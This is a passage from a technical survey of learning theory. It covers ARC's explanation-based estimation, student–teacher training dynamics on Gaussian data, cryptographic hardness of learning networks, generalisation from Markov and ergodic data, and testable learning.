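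The estimator also doesn't have to check that the explanation is true. ARC defends this with the example of a training algorithm that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average is unusually high by chance. No short argument could prove that the network is unusual, so the explaining algorithm E can only report what it observed, and the estimator has to accept the report without checking it. This is acceptable in the "train and explain" version because the accuracy guarantee already covers the explanations that E produces. Requiring checkable explanations would mean multiplying the estimator's allowed time by about the number of parameters.

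Cryptography poses a more serious problem for anyone who has only the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This technique can rewrite two programs of the same size and behaviour so that no efficient observer can tell which is which. If someone can hide a network's structure in this way, then in the worst case no efficient analysis of the weights will recover that structure.

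This objection doesn't refute the original principle, which requires only that a suitable explanation exists, and that explanation could contain the program from before the obfuscation. For the practical version, the Alignment Research Center researcher proposes watching the training and recording each piece of structure as it appears. This doesn't help when a network comes from a stranger who doesn't share the training record.

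Even with a full record, it is unclear what the explanation should look like. ARC's leading idea is compression. If a network has structure, a shorter program might quickly reproduce its weights, and that program could serve as the explanation. ARC has since said this doesn't quite work as stated. For example, a network might first apply a function to its own weights that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights might not reveal it.

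A former ARC researcher argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that finding explanations looks extremely hard. An explaining algorithm has limited time and space, so it must choose which parts of a network's behaviour to use them on, and he knows of no way to do this. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, partly agrees. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding explanations is not much harder than training the network at less than 50%.

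## Predicting what a network will learn from Gaussian data

The worst-case theorems about training use data chosen to be difficult or specially designed initial weights. When the inputs are instead i.i.d. Gaussian, the initial weights are random and another network supplies the labels, we can calculate for some models what training will produce and roughly how many examples it will need. For others, learning remains infeasible even though we know the input distribution exactly.

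### A student and a teacher

Physicists call the network being trained the student and the network that supplies the labels the teacher. Here both have d inputs and one hidden layer. The student is trained by online gradient descent on the squared error. Each example is new and independent of the earlier ones, so the student's weights form a Markov chain.

This chain has too many dimensions to study directly. With 784 inputs and three hidden units, the student has 2,352 first-layer weights. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, replaced them with a few overlaps. If wᵢ is the weight vector of student unit i and uₙ that of teacher unit n, the overlaps are the dot products

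Rᵢₙ = wᵢ · uₙ and Qᵢₖ = wᵢ · wₖ.

For Gaussian inputs x, the sums wᵢ · x and uₙ · x are jointly Gaussian. Their covariances are these overlaps and the teacher's own overlaps, which never change. The average error therefore depends only on these covariances. With three units in each network, 15 changing numbers replace 2,352 weights.

A single example changes each overlap by an amount of order 1/d, and the random part of these changes mostly averages out over d examples. For large d, the overlaps therefore follow a set of differential equations, with time measured as the number of examples divided by d. *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019) proves that the expected gap between the true overlaps and the solution is at most C(T)/√d during the first T·d examples, where C(T) doesn't depend on d but may grow quickly with T.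 The theorem requires a smooth, bounded activation, so it doesn't cover ReLU.

### One unit, and why nothing seems to happen at first

We can derive the equation by hand if each network has a single unit. The student computes f(w · x) and the teacher f(u · x), where w and u have length 1, so the only overlap that changes is m = w · u. We expand f in Hermite polynomials, scaled to have average square 1, and write cⱼ for the coefficient of degree j. As in the power series for random networks, only terms of equal degree are correlated, and those of degree j have covariance mʲ. The average squared error is therefore

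L(m) = 2 · [c₁²(1 − m) + c₂²(1 − m²) + c₃²(1 − m³) + …].

Gradient descent with small steps moves w towards u, except for the part of the movement that would change the length of w:

dw/dt = −L′(m) · (u − m·w).

Here t is the step size times the number of steps, and we ignore the noise from individual examples. Taking the dot product of both sides with u gives

dm/dt = 2(1 − m²) · (c₁² + 2c₂²m + 3c₃²m² + …).

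A random w has an overlap of about 1/√d with u, which is 0.01 if d = 10,000. With the linear target f(z) = z, the equation is dm/dt = 2(1 − m²), and m reaches 0.5 at about t = 0.27. With the third-order target f(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6, only c₃ is nonzero. The equation is then dm/dt = 6m²(1 − m²), and the right-hand side is almost 0 at the start:

| Overlap m | Time reached | Error, relative to the start |
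|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 8.3 | 100.0% |
| 0.1 | 15.0 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 16.4 | 87.5% |
| 0.99 | 16.9 | 3.0% |

The error barely moves for almost 90% of the time, then falls sharply. The plateau lasts about 1/(6m₀), where m₀ is the initial overlap, so a student that starts at 0.005 takes about twice as long as one that starts at 0.01, but both learn the same function. If m₀ is negative, the overlap rises towards 0 and slows down there, so the theorems below assume m₀ is positive whenever the sign matters.

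### The information exponent

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) turned this into a general rule. When student and teacher share an activation f, its information exponent k is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero Hermite coefficient. Near the start of training, the overlap m grows at a rate proportional to mᵏ⁻¹. ReLU and sigmoid have exponent 1, x² and |x| have exponent 2, and x³ − 3x has exponent 3. Plain x³ has exponent 1 because its Hermite expansion, (x³ − 3x) + 3x, includes a linear term.

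To get from k to a number of examples, we have to put the noise back in. Suppose training uses M examples with step size η. The noise moves the overlap by about η in a random direction at every step, which adds up to about η√M. This must not swamp the initial overlap of 1/√d, so η can be at most about 1/√(Md). For k of at least 3, the equation for m shows that leaving the plateau takes a total time ηM of about d^((k−2)/2). Combining the two conditions gives

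M ≈ dᵏ⁻¹.

The same argument gives M ≈ d for k = 1, and d times a power of log d for k = 2. When d = 10,000, the linear target needs on the order of 10,000 examples and the third-order target needs on the order of 100 million.

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, if the steps are suitably small, these numbers are enough up to logarithmic factors, and far fewer are not enough. They rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, which ordinary training doesn't do. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a similar lower bound without the rescaling and extends the analysis to deep networks.

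In their experiments with 3,000 inputs, training used almost all the data to leave the plateau, and different runs took very different paths through it. Runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 followed the calculated curve closely for both x² and x³ − 3x.

The theory can also predict when learning fails. If the student's activation g differs from the teacher's f, the products cⱼ(f)·cⱼ(g) replace the squares cⱼ² in the equation for m. For a linear student and the target x² − 1, every product is zero, so the average error is the same in every direction and the student moves at random. If the second-order product is positive and the fourth-order product is equally large but negative, the error is lowest at m = 1/√2, so the student settles at an overlap of about 0.71.

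### Reusing examples and changing the loss

The information exponent describes one training method, which uses each example once with the squared error. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) replaces the loss at each w with an average over nearby weights. This strengthens the signal relative to the noise and reduces the number of examples needed from about dᵏ⁻¹ to about d^(k/2). No method that uses the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input can do much better.

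Reusing examples avoids that limit. Training on an example with label y changes the student's output on that example by an amount that depends on y, so when the example appears again, the update contains y², y³ and so on, as if someone had transformed the labels. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) shows that this lets gradient descent learn targets that it would not learn in one pass over the same data.

The third-order target z³ − 3z shows why transforming the labels helps. It is above 2 only if z is above 2, so the average input among examples with labels above 2 points along u. The original labels have no linear part, but replacing each label with 1 if it exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise gives them one. The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve, and for this target it is 1.

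*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) applies this idea to training two-layer networks. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), reusing examples reduces the number needed to learn any polynomial target to d, up to logarithmic factors. If the learning rate is too small, however, the first update hardly changes the student's output and the old exponent applies again.

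For the third-order target with 10,000 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

| Method | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Hidden weights that barely move | 10¹² |
| One pass, ordinary loss | 10⁸ |
| One pass, smoothed loss | 10⁶ |
| Examples reused, suitable learning rate | 10⁴ |

The first row is for extremely wide networks in which training amounts to linear regression on fixed random features. A prediction of what a network will learn from a given amount of data can therefore be off by many orders of magnitude if it assumes the wrong training method.

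Targets that are even functions, such as x², gain less, because no transformation of their labels has a linear part, so the exponent stays at 2. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) shows that using the whole data set at every step can still reduce the number of examples needed for these targets. *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) points out that the information exponent also stops being a useful guide when the learner picks its own inputs, because the data are then no longer i.i.d.

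### Teachers with many units

Several hidden units can cause another kind of plateau. In Saad and Solla's main example, a student with three units learns from a teacher with three. Training quickly lowers the average error to about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a student that always outputs 0. Progress then stops because the three student units have become nearly alike, and each has an overlap of about 0.26 with every teacher unit.

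Identical units would receive identical updates and stay identical. But any small initial difference grows exponentially, by a factor of e roughly every 22d/η examples, where η is the learning rate in Saad and Solla's scaling. Eventually each student unit matches a different teacher unit. The initial weights determine which unit matches which, so the final weights are hard to predict, but every pairing gives the same function.

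The error of large models often falls smoothly, as a power of the training time or the amount of data, which researchers call a scaling law. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) shows how the many sudden drops in error while learning a large teacher can add up to a smooth curve. The teacher's units have weight vectors at right angles to each other, a shared even activation with an information exponent above 2, and output weights proportional to p^(−β) for units p = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

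Each unit has its own plateau, which ends at a time proportional to p^β, so the student learns the strongest units first. Once it has learned one, that unit contributes almost nothing to the error, and the remaining student units are free to find others. At time t, the student has learned the units up to about p = t^(1/β), in suitable units of time. The error that remains is the sum of the squared output weights of all the others:

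Σ q^(−2β) over q > p, which is about p^(1−2β)/(2β − 1).

When β is above 1/2, the error is proportional to t^(−(2β−1)/β), where t is the training time. With β = 0.8, doubling the training time multiplies the error by about 0.59. The error stops falling when the student has no unused units left, at a level proportional to m^(1−2β) for a student with m units. For the same β, doubling m multiplies this level by about 0.66.

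The same reasoning gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between width and training time. With this division and β = 0.8, the error should be inversely proportional to the cube root of the computation. In a simulation by Ren and colleagues with 2,048 inputs and 1,024 teacher units, the error fell slightly faster than predicted, which they attribute to the teacher's finite number of units.

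Their proof relies on long plateaus to keep the units apart, and activations with exponent 2 don't produce them. In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) studied the quadratic activation z² − 1, where the student's units interact throughout training, and found the same powers of time and width. Their analysis of training on individual examples requires the student's weight vectors to stay at right angles to one another, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

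The exponent alone doesn't always determine the training time for such teachers. If all output weights are equal, the second-order part of the target depends only on the space that the teacher's weight vectors span, because rotating the vectors within that space leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. The student has to find the individual vectors from higher-order terms. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) shows that the number of examples can still be proportional to d, since the student can search for the individual vectors within this much smaller space.

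All of these results require a teacher with a convenient structure, and the predicted powers depend on β, which we would have to know or estimate before training.

### Targets that stay hard with Gaussian inputs

Ohad Shamir proved in 2018 that neither a well-behaved input distribution nor a well-behaved target guarantees that gradient methods succeed. To show this for the input distribution, he used periodic targets such as cos(u · x) with a long vector u. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and a moderate number of units can approximate such a function closely.

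Suppose the input x has 100 coordinates and u has length 10. If v is another such vector at right angles to u, the average of cos(u · x)·cos(v · x) over Gaussian inputs is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Exponentially many targets of this kind are nearly uncorrelated with each other, and no single function can correlate noticeably with more than a few of them. The average gradient therefore barely depends on the target, as with parities, and a tiny error in the gradient hides the difference.

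This example also shows a weakness of the information exponent. The exponent of cos(10z) is 2, which suggests quick learning, even though its squared second-order coefficient is only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ and almost all of its average square comes from polynomials of degree around 100. The rule M ≈ dᵏ⁻¹ describes growth in d for a fixed activation, so it omits such constants.

Shamir's argument needs no unproved assumption about computation, but it applies only to methods that use gradients with limited accuracy. Min Jae Song, Ilias Zadik and Joan Bruna showed in 2021 that a different algorithm, based on finding short vectors in lattices, can learn some of these targets when the labels are almost perfectly accurate. With slightly noisier labels, every polynomial-time algorithm fails, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, an assumption that modern cryptography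 also relies on.

The second half of Shamir's result concerns well-behaved teachers with badly behaved inputs. If a teacher has badly behaved first-layer weights, we can often apply a linear transformation to the inputs so that a teacher with well-behaved weights produces the same labels. A learning method that is unaffected by linear transformations performs equally well on both versions. Shamir assumes that no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of many half-spaces, which are regions defined by many linear inequalities. It follows that there are input distributions on which no efficient method of this kind can learn teachers with well-behaved weights. This particular obstacle does not arise when the inputs are Gaussian.

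They don't rule out cryptographic ones. Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka proved in 2022 that learning ReLU networks with two hidden layers from Gaussian inputs is hard even when the labels contain no noise. They refined a construction by Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi that uses the signs of Gaussian inputs as fair coin flips, as the #P-hardness proof does.

Let h be a function of d bits that is hard to learn. The teacher uses steep ramps to compute h from the signs of its inputs, and outputs 0 if any input lands on a ramp. Someone with examples of h on random bit strings can turn them into examples of the teacher on Gaussian inputs. They multiply each bit, written as +1 or −1, by the absolute value of a fresh Gaussian number. The teacher's label is then 0 if any of the resulting numbers lands on a ramp, and the known value of h otherwise. An efficient algorithm for learning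 the teacher would therefore also learn h.

Chen and his co-authors prove, without any hardness assumption, that algorithms that use the data only through averages of limited precision need more than polynomially many averages. Their result for all other polynomial-time algorithms assumes the hardness of "learning with rounding", the cryptographic problem of finding a hidden vector from its products with random vectors after taking remainders and rounding them. Shuchen Li, Zadik and Manolis Zampetakis showed in 2024 that, under an assumption about lattices, networks with one hidden layer are already hard to learn if the labels have a little Gaussian noise.

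Someone designed these teachers' weights to hide a secret, so the theorems don't show that typical teachers are hard to learn. The result of training can also be easy to predict even when the target is hard to learn. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) reports an experiment in which a ReLU network with three hidden layers had to tell whether a 13 × 13 grid contained an even or odd number of black squares. The network learned the 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, which fits the paper's proofs that noisy training on parities fails. Taking the signs of Gaussian inputs gives the same task, so we can confidently predict an accuracy of about 50% on new inputs. It is harder to predict which wrong function the network will learn.

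### Whether training settles down

With fresh examples and a constant step size, the rule for updating the weights never changes, so the weights form a Markov chain. By the standard theory, the chain is ergodic if something pulls the weights back when they become very large and the noise can carry them from any starting point into a common region, where the distributions of the next state overlap. A penalty on large weights helps with the first condition, and noisy labels help with the second.

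Without noise in the labels, the chain can fail to be ergodic. If the student matches the teacher exactly, every gradient is 0 and the weights stop changing. Swapping two different hidden units, along with their output weights, gives another set of weights with the same property. The chain then has several stationary distributions, but this is harmless because they all describe the same function.

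Mukherjee and Fine (1994) study the case with label noise in *Asymptotics of Gradient-based Neural Network Training Algorithms*. For a single sigmoid unit with one weight, they report an exact proof that the weight has a limiting distribution, and show that it isn't Gaussian in general. For larger networks, they replace the update rule with a linear approximation near the teacher's weights. Under this approximation, the weights have a unique limiting distribution if the step size is small and no direction in weight space leaves the output unchanged. The mean of this distribution is the teacher's weights, and each weight has variance ησ²/2, where η is now the ordinary step size and σ² is the variance of the label noise. If η and σ² are both 0.1, a weight typically ends up within about 0.07 of its target.

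So the final function is a random one close to the teacher's, and a smaller step size brings it closer. Goldt and colleagues calculated the resulting error for a student with more units than its teacher. With sigmoid-like units, output weights fixed at 1 and a small learning rate, the error is about

(σ²η/2π) · (L + M/√3),

where M is the number of teacher units, L is the number of extra student units and η is again the scaled learning rate. The extra units have nothing to copy, so they only pick up noise. If the teacher has two units, a student with five ends up with about 3.6 times the error of a student with two. The formula agreed well with single training runs. When both layers were trained, the extra units did no harm in sigmoid networks and sometimes reduced the error.

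Even in the simplest case, the chain's values can stay correlated for thousands of steps. With a single weight and a step size of 0.1, Mukherjee and Fine had to keep only every 9,000th value to make successive kept values nearly uncorrelated, so a run of 810,000 steps gave only about 90 nearly independent values.

In high dimension, training can take impractically long to reach its long-run distribution. Suppose the student and teacher have different activations, chosen so that the average error is a constant plus m² − 3m⁴. The error is lowest at m = 1, but a barrier at m = 0.41 separates that minimum from 0. A student with random initial weights starts close to 0 and, by an argument of Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, stays near 0 for longer than any polynomial number of steps. With small steps, a student that starts at 0.9 moves to 1 and stays there. If noise makes the chain ergodic,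 both students have the same long-run distribution, but after any realistic amount of training they compute different functions.

Even without a barrier, slow convergence can make a long-run prediction misleading. For the third-order target with 10,000 inputs, the student is predicted to eventually copy the teacher, apart from a small error due to noise. But after a single pass through a million examples, it will still be on the plateau, with an overlap close to 0.

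## Learning from Markov and ergodic data, and testing the assumptions

Hoeffding's inequality and the student–teacher theorems assume independent examples. When the data come from one long run instead, what we can infer depends on how quickly the influence of past observations fades and whether we know that rate.

### What 10,000 dependent observations are worth

Take a quiet-or-busy sensor that keeps its state at each step with probability 0.99. By symmetry it is busy half the time in the long run. Suppose we don't know this and estimate the busy fraction from 10,000 readings. Readings k steps apart have correlation 0.98ᵏ, so the variance of their average is larger than for independent readings by a factor of about

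1 + 2·(0.98 + 0.98² + 0.98³ + …) = 1.98/0.02 = 99.

The 10,000 readings are therefore worth about 101 independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, use the general formula for correlations of the form ρᵏ:

N_eff ≈ N · (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The result is easy to believe because the sensor stays in each state for 100 steps on average, so the run contains about 100 stretches in a single state. The estimated fraction is typically off by 0.05, compared with 0.005 for 10,000 independent readings.

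The same run is far more informative about the sensor's switching probability. Whether the sensor switches at one step is independent of whether it switched at any other, so all 9,999 transitions count as independent evidence, and the typical error of the estimate is only 0.001.

The mixing time doesn't determine the effective sample size either. A sensor that switches with probability 0.99 has ρ = −0.98. Its readings almost always alternate, so 10,000 of them estimate the busy fraction as accurately as almost a million independent ones. Yet this sensor and the earlier one both take 35 steps to come within 0.25 of their long-run probabilities.

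### Error bounds when the mixing time is known

Blocking is the standard way to extend a theorem about independent data to dependent data. We keep one reading in every 400. Given one kept reading, the next is busy with a probability that differs from 1/2 by 0.98⁴⁰⁰/2, or about 0.00015. We can therefore replace the 25 kept readings with 25 independent ones, and the two lists will differ with probability at most 24 × 0.00015, which is below 0.4%. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the error by 0.27 with about 95% confidence.

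This works for any theorem about independent samples, including those that bound the error of every network with a given architecture at once, but the effective sample size falls from N to roughly N divided by both the mixing time and a logarithmic factor. When the influence of the past fades exponentially, *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) uses blocks of about (log n)² observations to analyse very large networks trained by gradient descent.

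Blocking often gives loose bounds. In the example, it guarantees an error below 0.27, but the average of all 10,000 readings is typically off by less than 0.05. Gahtan and Bronstein's bounds for convolutional networks were orders of magnitude larger than the gaps they measured between training and test error. Their theorem also concerns the error on the kept examples, but they trained their networks on all the examples.

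Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, worked out when dependence between examples unavoidably increases the error of linear regression. With d inputs, noise variance σ² and T independent examples, the best achievable excess error is about σ²d/T. On Markov data with mixing time τ, it is about τσ²d/T in the worst case, and using only about one in every τ examples achieves this up to logarithmic factors. But if each label has its own independent noise, the factor τ disappears from this term.

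For example, averaging 100 readings taken in the same sensor state reduces the label error if the noise is new at each step, but not if the error depends only on the state, because every reading then repeats the same error.

Bresler and colleagues give Markov chains with independent noise on which ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size still loses the factor τ. When the noise depends on the state, the algorithm's average weights can stay off target by an amount proportional to the step size, however long it runs.

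*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) extends this favorable result to squared error and many other classes of functions. For long runs of data, the main term of the bound depends on how correlated the prediction errors are, and the mixing time affects only a smaller term. If the class isn't convex, and sets of networks generally aren't, either it must contain the true regression function or we must change the fitting method.

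Gahtan and Bronstein trained networks to predict the next value of a sequence in which each value is ρ times the last plus independent noise. At a fixed effective sample size of 2,000, the gap between training and test error was 0.018 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.074 for ρ = 0.2. They suggest that strong dependence can help a network generalise. However, to match the effective sample sizes, they gave the networks 18,000 values for ρ = 0.8 and only 3,000 for ρ = 0.2. Effective sample size measures how well a run determines an average, but the noise in this prediction task is new at every step, so the extra data could explain the difference. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p < 0.001, because the published means and standard deviations, from 12 runs at each ρ, give a p-value of about 0.04.

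*Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory* (Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco, 2026) proves error bounds for predicting a Markov chain's next state from a single run. The run can start from any state, not just from the chain's long-run distribution, provided the chain approaches that distribution exponentially fast from every state. The learner uses kernel methods, a form of regression on fixed features. The bounds also cover a source whose next state depends on the last p states, because the list of the last p states is itself a Markov chain.

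### Two theorems about ergodic sources

If we know only that the source is stationary and ergodic, the average of any one quantity still converges to its true value. Adams and Nobel (2010), in *Uniform convergence of Vapnik-Chervonenkis classes under ergodic sampling*, prove that for every such source and any countable collection of sets with finite VC dimension, the largest error in the sets' observed frequencies goes to 0.

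ReLU networks with a fixed architecture, rational weights and a yes-or-no output form such a collection. Their training errors therefore converge uniformly to their true errors. If we could always find the network with the lowest training error, its true error would approach the lowest that the architecture allows.

The theorem needs some condition like countability. Suppose a point moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a full turn at each step, and each starting point defines the set of all positions the point ever visits, past and future. Any two of these sets are either identical or disjoint, so the VC dimension is 1. Each set is countable, so it has probability 0. But every observation in a run belongs to the same set, so that set's observed frequency is always 1.

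Nobel (1999), in *Limits to classification and regression estimation from ergodic processes*, proves that no procedure learns the best yes-or-no classifier for every stationary ergodic source, even as the amount of data goes to infinity. This seems to contradict the results above.

The two theorems are compatible because Adams and Nobel fix the collection in advance, and it may not contain the best classifier. To approach the best classifier for every source, we would have to use wider networks as the data grow. With independent data we know how fast to widen them, because the same bound on how quickly training errors become reliable holds for every source. Ergodic sources have no such bound, and if we widen the network too soon, it fits chance patterns in the observed data. Each source has a schedule that is slow enough, but by Nobel's theorem no procedure can find one for every source,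 even by adapting to the data.

Prior knowledge about the best predictor can remove the obstacle. *Regression estimation from an individual stable sequence* (2007) describes methods that work for every ergodic source whose regression function is never steeper than a known limit L.

No convergence rate can hold for all ergodic sources, because no fixed number of observations N is enough to estimate an average to within 0.1 for every source. For any N, a sensor that switches between busy and idle with probability 1/(100N) at each step is ergodic and is busy half the time in the long run. But it has a 99% chance of never switching in N steps, and then the estimated fraction of busy time is 0 or 1 instead of 1/2.

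*Computational limits to nonparametric estimation for ergodic processes* (Takahashi, 2010) shows that, when the rate is unknown, for any countable list of estimators there is an ergodic source of 0s and 1s whose distribution none of them can estimate to arbitrary accuracy. There are only countably many computer programs, so there is a single source whose distribution no program can estimate to arbitrary accuracy.

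### Forecasting the next observation

A forecaster sees a growing sequence of 0s and 1s and, at each step, estimates the probability that the next symbol is 1. David Bailey proved in 1976 that no forecaster's error converges to 0 for every ergodic source, and Boris Ryabko found a simpler argument in 1988. *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives a short version of the proof.

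It uses a Markov chain whose states are 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The chain always goes from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2. From any later state s, it goes to s + 1 or back to 0, with probability 1/2 each. The forecaster sees only the state's label. States 0 and 1 have label 0, and the even states from 2 onwards have label 1. An adversary who knows the forecasting method chooses the labels of 3, 5, 7 and so on, one at a time.

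When a run that starts in state 0 first reaches state 6, it has not yet visited state 7, so the forecast at that moment can't depend on state 7's label. The next state is 0 or 7 with equal probability, so the true probability of seeing a 1 is 1/2 if state 7 has label 1, and 0 if it has label 0. The adversary chooses label 0 if the forecast is more likely than not to be at least 1/4, and label 1 otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/2.

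The adversary repeats this for every odd state. A run starts in state 0 with probability 1/4, and the adversary always chooses the likelier case, so each trap works with probability at least 1/8. Therefore, with probability at least 1/8, the forecaster makes infinitely many errors of at least 1/4.

The difficulty arises because the run keeps reaching states it has never visited, and the data contain no information about what follows them. Slow mixing isn't the cause. From any state, this chain is at 0 four steps later with probability at least 1/8, so the influence of the starting state fades quickly.

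Such moments are rare, because the chain takes around 4ᵏ steps to first reach state 2k. A run of a million steps contains only about ten of them. Györfi and colleagues point out that some forecasters do succeed in a weaker sense. For every ergodic source of 0s and 1s, the probability that they are noticeably wrong at step n goes to 0 as n grows. If we know that only the last three symbols matter, we can count what followed each of the eight possible patterns, and the error of the resulting forecasts does go to 0 and stay there.

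### Recognising a Markov chain

Much depends on these assumptions, but a single run can't show whether a source is ergodic. A recording that is always busy could come from an ergodic source that is always busy, or from the non-ergodic sensor whose state is set by a coin flip at the start. This ambiguity matters little when we want to predict that same run. The "ergodicity detection" method in *Ergodicity detection algorithms* (Süzen, 2025) compares the average along a run with the average over all possible states, but the user must already know the average over states.

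Markov structure is partly testable. The order of a Markov chain is the number of past symbols that affect the next one. *Order Estimation of Markov Chains* (Morvai and Weiss, 2005) constructs an estimator of the order for any stationary ergodic source with a finite or countable set of symbols. For each k, the estimator compares how often each symbol follows the last k symbols with how often it follows longer, frequent patterns. It then picks the smallest k for which the differences are below a threshold that shrinks as the run gets longer. The estimate eventually settles on the true order if the source is a Markov chain, and grows without limit otherwise.

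The estimator eventually determines correctly whether the order is below 5, but it can't determine whether the process is a Markov chain of some finite order, because an estimate that has stayed at 7 for a million steps might still increase. In *On Classifying Processes* (2005), Morvai and Weiss prove that no other test can determine this either.

For any proposed test, their proof builds an ergodic source on which the test's output switches between "yes" and "no" forever. It begins with fair coin flips, which are a Markov chain of order 0, and runs the test until it almost certainly outputs "yes", say after N₁ symbols. Some source that isn't a Markov chain of any order has nearly the same statistics for strings of N₁ symbols. On this new source, the test still tends to output "yes" after N₁ symbols but must eventually switch to "no", say after N₂. Some Markov chain of order at most N₂ has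 exactly the same statistics for strings of N₂ symbols, so on that chain the test must later switch back to "yes". Repeating these steps gives a sequence of sources that converges to the required ergodic source.

In the forecasting example, once the symbols 0, 0, 1 appear in a row, nothing earlier affects the future. Such a string is called a memory word, and it is minimal if no shorter ending of it is also a memory word. Morvai and Weiss (2008) show in *Estimating the Lengths of Memory Words* that one can estimate the length of the longest minimal memory word from a single run, but that no method can estimate the length of the shortest.

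### Estimating the mixing time from one run

If we assume a Markov chain with finitely many states, we can estimate the mixing time from the data. For the sensor that keeps its state with probability 0.99, a run of 10,000 steps contains about 100 switches, give or take 20. The estimated switching probability is then between 0.008 and 0.012, so the effective sample size is between about 80 and 120.

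*Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a confidence interval for the mixing time from a single run alone. The method works for any finite chain that is reversible, meaning that a long run has the same statistics when played backwards. Ignoring logarithms, a good estimate requires about 1/(γπ) steps, where π is the long-run probability of the rarest state and γ is the spectral gap, which is 0.02 for this sensor. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) covers chains that aren't reversible.

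The dependence on the rarest state is partly unavoidable, because a run that hasn't visited a state contains no information about how long the chain gets stuck there. Hsu and colleagues prove that even for chains with two states, no estimator is reliable on runs much shorter than 1/π.

An iterated network with noise has too many states for this approach, but we know its weights and can sometimes use them to calculate an overlap bound instead. We can also restart the network in any state, which makes testing for mixing easier. Neither advantage solves the problem in general. Hsu and colleagues cite complexity results showing that many convergence questions are hard when a circuit describes a chain with exponentially many states.

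### Certifying enough of the Gaussian assumption

Gaussian inputs are as hard to verify as Markov structure, even with independent samples. Suppose someone draws a trillion points from a Gaussian, stores them, and then picks inputs from this list at random. The list has probability 0 under a true Gaussian, so the two distributions are as different as possible. But a sample of 10,000 inputs has only about a 0.00005 probability of containing a repeat, and without repeats it looks exactly like Gaussian data. For any larger sample, a long enough list would make repeats just as unlikely.

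Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, avoid this by testing only what a learning algorithm needs. They pair a learner with a tester and require two things:

- If the inputs really are Gaussian, the tester probably accepts.
- For every distribution of inputs and labels, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner then breaks its guarantee.

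This is now called testable learning. The main example is a half-space, a rule that outputs "yes" when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. An adversary may have corrupted some labels, so even the best half-space makes errors. The learner must come within ε of the best half-space's error rate. With n Gaussian inputs, this takes about n^(1/ε²) time, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For arbitrary inputs, all known algorithms take exponential time.

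The tester estimates the low-order moments of the inputs, such as the averages of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁⁴, and compares them with the Gaussian values. The learner fits a low-degree polynomial to the labels. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that low-degree polynomials approximate half-spaces well whenever enough moments are close to Gaussian, even if the distribution differs from a Gaussian in other ways. The stored list of a trillion points passes the test, and the learner's guarantee holds for it.

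The test can accept an input that is not Gaussian. Suppose a single input is 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each. Its average square is 1 and its average fourth power is 3, as for a Gaussian. A test of moments up to the fifth would accept it, although it takes only three values. A test that also checked the sixth moment would reject it, because that moment is 9 instead of 15.

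If the tester accepts, we can be confident that no half-space is better than the learned rule by more than ε. A held-out labelled sample can't provide this certificate, because it only measures how often the learned rule is wrong.

Testing initially added to the running time, since Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's pair takes about n^(1/ε⁴) time. Aravind Gollakota, Adam Klivans and Pravesh Kothari soon reduced this to n^(1/ε²), the same as the best known learner without a test. That is polynomial for a fixed ε but far from practical, because ε = 0.1 gives an exponent on the order of 100. *Testable Testing* (2026) cites later papers that extend the idea to polynomial thresholds, to assumptions about label noise, and to data whose distribution changes between training and use.

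Testing a Gaussian assumption can make learning much slower. For convex sets in n dimensions, a learner that relies on the assumption takes time of about n^√n for a fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester and learner together need time exponential in n. The reason again involves inputs drawn from a stored list of Gaussian points. In high dimensions, even if the list is exponentially long, usually none of its points lies in the convex hull of the others, so some convex set fits any labelling of the list perfectly. If the labels are random, a learner that has seen a tenth of the list can only guess the rest, while the best convex set makes no errors. Yet a tester that sees no repeats can't distinguish this case from true Gaussian inputs with random labels, where no rule does better than guessing and the learner's errors are unavoidable.

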